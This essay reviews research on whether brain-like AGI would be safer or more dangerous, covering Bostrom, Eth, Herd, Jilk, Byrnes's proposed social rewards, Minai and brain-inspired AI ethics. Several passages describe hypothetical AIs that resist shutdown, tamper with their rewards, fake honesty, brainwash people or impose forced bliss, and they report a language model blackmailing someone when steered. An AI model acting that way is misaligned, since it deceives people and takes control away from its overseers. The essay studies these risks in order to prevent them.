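Another objection comes from the history of AI. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power, above all search and learning, had repeatedly outperformed programs built on human knowledge of a task, as in chess. This counts strongly against programming in people's ideas about how they think. It counts less against Byrnes's proposal, because an algorithm that learns nearly everything from experience is itself a general method. Still, a simpler method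 with more computing power may achieve the same results first.

Language models have advanced very far with little help from neuroscience. Byrnes argues that, unlike humans, they can't really "figure things out" beyond what people already know, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating text. He thinks high scores on difficult exams have distracted enthusiasts from this limitation. People invented language, science and an economy from nothing, and in his view billions of today's language models could not do so in thousands of years. He also proposes a more practical test, in which an AI founds a company and builds it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

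He wrote this before October 2026, when Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many published results relied on this long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A system that could only imitate its training text would have been far more likely to keep assuming it. In the same month, OpenAI's models proved a major conjecture about waves that had been open since 1991. The claim that language models can't go beyond human knowledge can no longer be defended, at least in mathematics.

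The evidence for Byrnes's claim is stronger on open-ended work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. A model can try many approaches to a proof and keep what works because a computer can check the result, but there is no such check for a business plan, which may take years to fail. Nobody has reported a language model passing Byrnes's company test.

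A model that fails a test isn't necessarily missing an ingredient, though, because the next model may pass with the same ingredients and more training. An earlier version of Byrnes's series named one missing ingredient, the ability to form thoughts that combine immediate actions with long-term plans inside a model of the world. A reader suggested that language models that plan in written steps might already have it, and Byrnes deleted the passage. He still thinks something like the claim is true, but says it would take work to pin down.

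Continual learning is a better candidate. It is central to Byrnes's picture of a brain-like AGI, and language models with fixed weights lack it. The mathematical results show that a model can make discoveries without this ability. Running a company for years would be a harder test, because so much of what a founder needs to know comes from the company's own mistakes. If models with fixed weights and good notes learn to run one, continual learning wasn't essential. If they get better at proofs but keep repeating the same mistakes month after month, Byrnes is probably right that something is missing.

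## Would a brain-like machine be easier or harder to make safe?

Everyone has years of practice at understanding people, so a machine that thinks like a person might be easier to predict and correct than a more alien one. But people can be very dangerous, and a partial copy of a human mind might lack whatever keeps most of them from doing serious harm. The machine's safety would therefore depend largely on which parts of the brain engineers copied.

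### The case against a halfway copy

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Superintelligence* and considered a loosely brain-inspired machine the least safe.

| Route | How engineers would build it | For its safety | Against its safety |
|---|---|---|---|
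| Designed from scratch | Programmers devise the algorithms themselves | A cleaner design, easier to align with chosen values | Someone has to specify human values, and the machine might improve itself very quickly |
| Loosely brain-inspired | They copy some key features of the brain | Little, in Bostrom's view | Messy like a brain, but without built-in compassion |
| Emulation | They scan one person's brain and run a model of it | It keeps that person's compassion and other values | Perhaps messier still, and it keeps that person's faults |

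Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. As a machine becomes more like a brain, its expected safety first falls because its design gets messier, then rises steeply as the machine begins to contain human values. The curve illustrates these two assumptions and isn't based on data. It also treats similarity to the brain as a single quantity, but a machine that copied everything except the circuits behind compassion would be very similar to a brain and might still be extremely dangerous.

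Eth and Bostrom disagree about whether brain emulations or designed AI should come first. Bostrom leans towards designed AI. He expects it to end up the most powerful, since the brain's architecture doesn't limit it, so humanity will have to survive its arrival anyway. Developing emulations first would add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulations could help with the later transition to designed AI. People could choose intelligent and ethical volunteers to emulate, screen the emulations using psychiatric methods, and run them much faster than a living brain.

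Eth also argues that a bad emulation would be a limited danger, because there were already 7 billion people and none had taken over the world. But Eth cites an estimate that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation would do almost three years of thinking every day, so one more person is a poor comparison. Eth acknowledges that market competition might also favour profitable emulations over ethical ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an emulation might behave less morally than the original person, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

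Research on emulation could also help engineers build the halfway machine. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, therefore says that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who worry less about brain-inspired AI. Eth proposes developing tiny probes that record activity inside living synapses, because emulation depends on such details more than the halfway machine does. But Eth also says the probes would help reveal how neural circuits work, which builders of a halfway machine need to know. And since human emulation is probably decades away, it is hard to see how it could come first.

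### Psychology as a safety tool

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly were more hopeful about brain-inspired machines. In 2017 they argued that reasoning from human psychology is appropriate, even crucial, for a machine that imitates the essential computations of human thought, though not for other kinds of AGI. Engineers could use what is known about human drives to foresee dangers and plan the machine's training. The four researchers also suggested that drives towards social interaction might be essential for developing intelligence. If so, engineers would have a practical reason to include these drives, and could build friendly behaviour on them.

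This is the causal connection that Hesse wanted in an analogy. If a drive makes people seek company and the machine has the same drive, that is a good reason to expect similar behaviour. But the argument applies only to what engineers copy. Bostrom worried that someone who copied the cortex alone could not infer that the machine would feel compassion.

A common objection to brain-inspired designs is that nobody could prove them safe. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports the reply that safety proofs will probably be hard for any kind of AGI. Later experience supports that reply, since developers can't prove language models safe either.

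### Goals that drift

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, the same four researchers, Herd, Read and colleagues, examined human-like motivation more closely. They start from the fact that people come to value whatever predicts a reward. Many people, for example, come to want money for itself and not only for what it buys. Learning values this way makes people flexible, but it also means that their goals change over time, which Herd and colleagues call motivation drift.

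Hard-coding the machine's goals, the obvious remedy, worsens representation drift, in which a goal's meaning changes while its wording stays the same. Suppose programmers tell a machine to make as many diamonds as possible, and define a diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. When the machine learns about quarks, it may interpret that definition differently.

People have some protection against this. A Christian who loses their faith often still believes in helping the poor, because they have come to value it for its own sake. Herd and colleagues therefore concluded that copying human motivation would be "both easier and safer" than fixing goals by hand.

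They also saw a serious danger in it. Suppose someone is offered a device that would keep them in permanent ecstasy, pausing only long enough for them to eat and stay healthy. They will refuse if they judge the offer by their current goals, because they would stop caring about those goals, but they will accept if they add up future pleasure. An AI that can edit its own reward system actually faces this choice, and if it accepts, it has a reason to eliminate anyone who might switch it off.

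Checking every decision against current goals would help but would take a lot of computing. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which stored values guide the machine's thoughts, but it fully predicts the results of an action before taking it. They think preventing a machine from tampering with its rewards might be possible in principle but too difficult in practice.

### Herd's change of mind

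In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd still endorses much of the 2017 reasoning but no longer its "rather optimistic conclusions". He says he only half endorsed those at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors.

In the discussion below the post, he gives two reasons why the approach isn't enough. A human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. And even with those instincts, people behave well partly because of the society around them, which an AGI would not share. He notes that ordinary people have gone along with atrocities because they feared for their families if they refused.

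The point about society is more damaging, because better neuroscience wouldn't address it. Herd still thinks comparing AI to people is useful, mainly as a warning. People are competent, pursue goals, deceive one another and are sometimes very dangerous, so they show what a capable machine without their social instincts might do.

Jilk remains in favour of building a brain-like machine. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* argues for one that is brain-like throughout and brought up much like a child, in a caring environment. The detached-lever objection is that kindness shapes a child only through mechanisms the child already has. Somebody would have to build those mechanisms into the machine, and Steven Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how.

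### Filling in the reward function

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex and the other parts that learn, and the steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the innate drives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. What an adult has learned is far too complicated to understand directly, so he studies the drives that guided the learning.

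In a brain-like AGI, the learning subsystem would have three main jobs:

- a world model predicts what would happen if the machine acted in a certain way;
- a "critic" estimates how much reward would follow;
- an "actor" selects what to think or do, and rewards adjust its choices.

A brain-like machine's goals depend mostly on its reward function, which programmers write. If they reward the machine for making batteries, the same algorithms that lead a child to seek friends could produce a machine that cares only about batteries.

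In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that programmers have built a powerful brain-like AGI, a "ruthless sociopath" that will lie and cheat to get its reward. In this scenario, other groups will probably build their own within a year or two, and the programmers ask him what reward function to use instead. He considers the problem unsolved and expects such a scenario to end in human extinction, but he is looking for the plan most likely to work.

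Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), a podcast episode, contrasts "controlled AGI" with "social-instinct AGI". Byrnes's notes develop the second idea, using human social drives as a starting point. He proposes four rewards, which depend on whether someone is a friend or an enemy and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | A friend | An enemy |
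|---|---|---|
| What they feel in general | Sympathy Reward: it is pleasant to think they are happy | Schadenfreude Reward: it is pleasant to think they are suffering |
| What they feel when thinking about you | Approval Reward: it is pleasant to think they like or admire you | Provocation Reward: it is pleasant to upset them |

Byrnes would leave out the rewards involving enemies. He considers Approval Reward especially important because it can work without a real audience. A child who enjoys a parent's praise may later enjoy imagining it, and then take pride in being the sort of person who deserves it. Byrnes points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon hero, whom they couldn't manipulate into liking them. This kind of pride might keep a machine honest when nobody is watching.

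### Why sympathy isn't enough

A machine with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure and avoid pain, and it wouldn't care how. Byrnes fears that it might strap everyone to a heroin drip. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't produce any more pleasure once it was off.

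Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the machine care about people's wishes and about its own conduct. Byrnes argues that some balance between sympathy and Approval Reward must work. Overwhelmingly strong sympathy would lead the machine to impose bliss on everyone, and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect, so at some strength in between, sympathy should influence the machine without overriding everything else.

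An invented example shows a difficulty with this argument. Suppose a machine scores each plan by the formula

score = w × pleasure + pride

where w is the strength of its sympathy. Letting people live ordinary lives produces 5 units of pleasure and no change in pride. Forcing bliss on them produces 10 units of pleasure but costs the machine 20 units of pride. With w = 1, ordinary life wins by 5 to −10. Forced bliss wins only if w is above 4.

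Now suppose the machine invents a way to produce 100 units of pleasure. With w still at 1, forced bliss scores 80 and is easily the highest-scoring option. There may therefore be a safe balance for each level of technology but no single balance that is safe for all of them. The machine would need a sense of pride that grew with the temptation, or one that ruled out some actions regardless of what they achieved. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows the right setting.

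### Three ways it could go wrong

Byrnes worries that a brain-like machine might care about the wrong things. He thinks people have innate detectors that trigger social feelings in response to faces, voices and other signs of a fellow human. Such detectors can make mistakes. A machine that failed to recognise people as worthy of sympathy could treat them as people treat bacteria, while one that cared about teddy bears might give them resources that people needed.

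Better face recognition wouldn't solve this completely, because people also avoid sympathy when it is unpleasant. Someone who would feel bad about another person's suffering has a motive to stop thinking of the sufferer as a person. Byrnes leans towards making the machine care specifically about people, and relying on people's concern for animals to protect the animals.

He also worries that good behaviour depends on a rough balance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent machine might know that nobody could catch it. If it wanted admiration above all, it could also brainwash people into adoring it.

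But Byrnes notices that he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He also hates to be caught in a lie, even when the other person wouldn't mind. He concludes that he cares about being honest, not only about avoiding disapproval. He thinks such virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the motivation develops in the right way. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, especially since he has never had that much power over others.

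Byrnes still worries that the desire for good outcomes will gradually override the virtues. A machine that wanted hedonium and also respected social norms might slowly change the norms until people accepted hedonium. The hopeful reply is that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes now thinks that the problem isn't unsolvable in principle, but that the machine could still get the balance wrong.

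### Honesty or the appearance of honesty?

To give the machine the right virtues, programmers could choose whom it admires, which parents of teenagers can't do. They could use software that recognises particular people on video. But if the machine wants someone's approval, it may learn to seem honest to that person without being honest. Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn, because the person reacts to what they see.

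Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the machine enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then takes pride in being one. Similarly, a machine that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and take pride in doing the same. He would have the machine, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd," study the dangers of superintelligence and discuss the options with people.

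He calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail. People might ignore the machine's advice, for example, or the machine might act on its own. He admits that the design resembles his own temperament, and that nobody who knew only about algorithms would have come up with anything so convoluted.

The plan also faces a version of the problem that Herd and colleagues described. Programmers could keep correcting the machine's sense of right and wrong with new examples, but in unfamiliar situations those examples may reward something the programmers didn't intend. If they stop, the machine will keep learning about the world, and its old values may come to mean something else. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no solution.

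### How much of this is neuroscience?

The steps in Byrnes's argument have very different levels of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Rewards shape what people and other mammals learn | Well-established neuroscience, including research on dopamine |
| Most of the brain learns from scratch, guided by innate drives | A disputed theory, and the 96% is a rough estimate |
| One kind of circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward | A hypothesis that Byrnes calls a sketch |
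| Similar rewards would produce similar kindness in a machine | Conjecture, since nobody has built such a machine |
| A dislike of confusion would grow into lasting honesty | Conjecture, based largely on Byrnes's own experience |

Even if the neuroscience were right, it might not apply to machines. Byrnes notes that human social drives have always operated in a human body and culture, and at human speed. Still, his method has an advantage over Jilk's. He says which reward is supposed to produce which behaviour, so researchers could test parts of the theory on simpler learners. For instance, they could train agents with and without something like Approval Reward and see which ones cheat when nobody can catch them.

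### Human-like or alien?

A more general argument is that a machine of human ability would be dangerous whether or not it worked like a person. If its abilities came from the same sources as people's, its developers could increase them very quickly. They could run many copies, speed them up, or enlarge the part that corresponds to the cortex. They might also let the copies share thoughts directly, so that each could use the others' best ideas.

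If a machine did not work like a human brain, people could not understand it the way they usually understand one another. We can guess what someone will do with a coffee cup because cups mean much the same to them as to us. With an alien mind, we could only observe its behaviour and look for patterns, and those patterns might not hold when its circumstances changed.

Eth expects brain emulations to improve slowly because the brain is messy and hard to redesign. This seems right about redesign, but people could copy an emulation or run it on faster chips without understanding how it works. A thousand copies working at 1,000 times human speed would do a million days of human work every day. A brain-like AGI might also be easier to improve than an emulation, because its programmers would have written its learning algorithms.

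The two dangers can occur together. Byrnes's battery-maker would think like a person and scale up like one, but its motives would be alien. Human psychology might help us predict how it would plan but give us very little insight into its goals.

Language models fit neither description well. They learned human concepts from human text, so analogies to people often work. When researchers amplify a model's pattern for "desperate", it blackmails someone more often, which is a reaction people can recognise. Herd also argues that agents built on language models are more human-like than the single-minded maximisers of older AI theory, and that better memory will increase the resemblance. But these models learn in ways that people don't, and post-training has made them worse at predicting human choices.

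Researchers can also understand a mind by examining its internals, without relying on analogy. They located the "desperate" pattern inside the network instead of inferring it from behaviour, and they could do the same with a less human-like system. Such understanding is still patchy, and it may become harder to obtain if reinforcement learning takes models further from anything in human text.

Companies already run language models in enormous numbers of copies, so rapid scaling is not unique to human-like machines. There are also more than these two cases, because a machine can resemble people in its concepts, its way of learning or its motives. Each kind of resemblance helps predict different things.

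### Should we expect AGI to behave like an animal?

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that people expect too much obedience from AGI because they ignore the only general intelligence that exists, that of animals and especially humans. To deal with endless unexpected situations, a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need autonomy, imagination, drives of its own and the ability to keep learning, which would also let it deceive and disobey.

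Minai concludes that perfect alignment with human wishes is impossible for such an agent. We should aim for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is about what we expect from decent people and well-trained dogs.

Drexler's objection applies here too, since a capable AI need not share the drives that animals evolved. Lifelong learning isn't always necessary either, because language models can prove theorems without it. Minai could rightly answer that proving theorems is much simpler than looking after elderly people. But a machine that needs some flexibility doesn't necessarily need every animal drive, such as self-preservation.

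Minai's proposed standard may also be too low for machines that developers can copy. Suppose a million copies each make 1,000 decisions a day, and 99.9999% of the decisions are acceptable. That leaves 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day. If the copies share a fault, many may go wrong in the same way at once. We tolerate imperfect people partly because their faults differ and each person has limited power.

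Minai recommends making AGI more like a biological agent so that people and machines can understand each other better. Under this proposal, AGI would have innate features that make it easier to align and would learn ethics in stages from the beginning. Minai compares the current practice of training a base model first and correcting it later to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

Evidence from language models gives this comparison only limited support. Tice and colleagues found that examples of well-behaved AIs worked nearly as well when added at the very end of pre-training as when spread throughout it. A system that kept learning for years might be different, since Minai also expects early values to constrain what an agent learns later. Minai accepts that even values learned this way could fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

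### Ethical questions about copying the brain

*A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) examines whether brain-inspired AI raises ethical problems of its own and finds that it makes several familiar ones worse. Many people regard the brain as a model of efficiency, so the label "brain-inspired" may lead them to place too much trust in a system that copies only a small part of a brain. A system that keeps learning is also harder to supervise, because its behavior may change after its developers have tested it.

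Designers who rely on data from adult brains may miss the greater flexibility of young ones. They may also reproduce human weaknesses along with strengths. Farisco and colleagues suspect that some enthusiasm for copying the brain comes from our difficulty in imagining any other kind of intelligence.

They also ask whether a machine that reproduced the abilities behind human moral judgment would be a moral agent, responsible for what it did. They think today's AI is too narrow and inflexible to be one, but that the question might become serious for a human-level, brain-inspired machine.

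Whether such a machine could suffer is separate from whether it could be responsible for its actions, since a newborn baby can suffer but isn't responsible for anything. Farisco and colleagues mention artificial suffering mainly as something the public may fear, especially people who think that a person is nothing more than their brain. The fear has some basis. Copying more of the brain's processing makes consciousness more likely if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, though copying it on a chip makes no difference if consciousness depends on living tissue. Someone unsure which view is right should therefore think a close copy more likely to have moral status than a system with nothing in common with a brain.

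How much more likely a brain-like machine is to feel pain depends on what engineers copy from the brain. Running a language model on a chip that imitates neurons changes very little about what the model computes. An emulation of a whole human brain would be the most likely to feel pain, because it would reproduce whatever processing produces pain in a person. A brain-like AGI with its own innate drives would fall in between.

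We can predict a machine's behaviour without settling whether it is sentient. In Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the idea of sentient AI a category error. He still largely agrees that picturing AIs as people living inside computers prepares us for the future better than avoiding every human comparison.

For Byrnes's programme, though, safety and moral status may be hard to separate. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward work only if the machine can recognise what people feel. Programmers could give it human-like emotions, so that it would understand people's feelings through its own. Or they could let it watch many videos of people, then find and label the concepts of emotion it had formed. Byrnes leans towards labelling, which might avoid creating something that suffers. But he doesn't yet know whether a machine without human-like emotions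 could develop the pride in honesty that his favourite plan needs.
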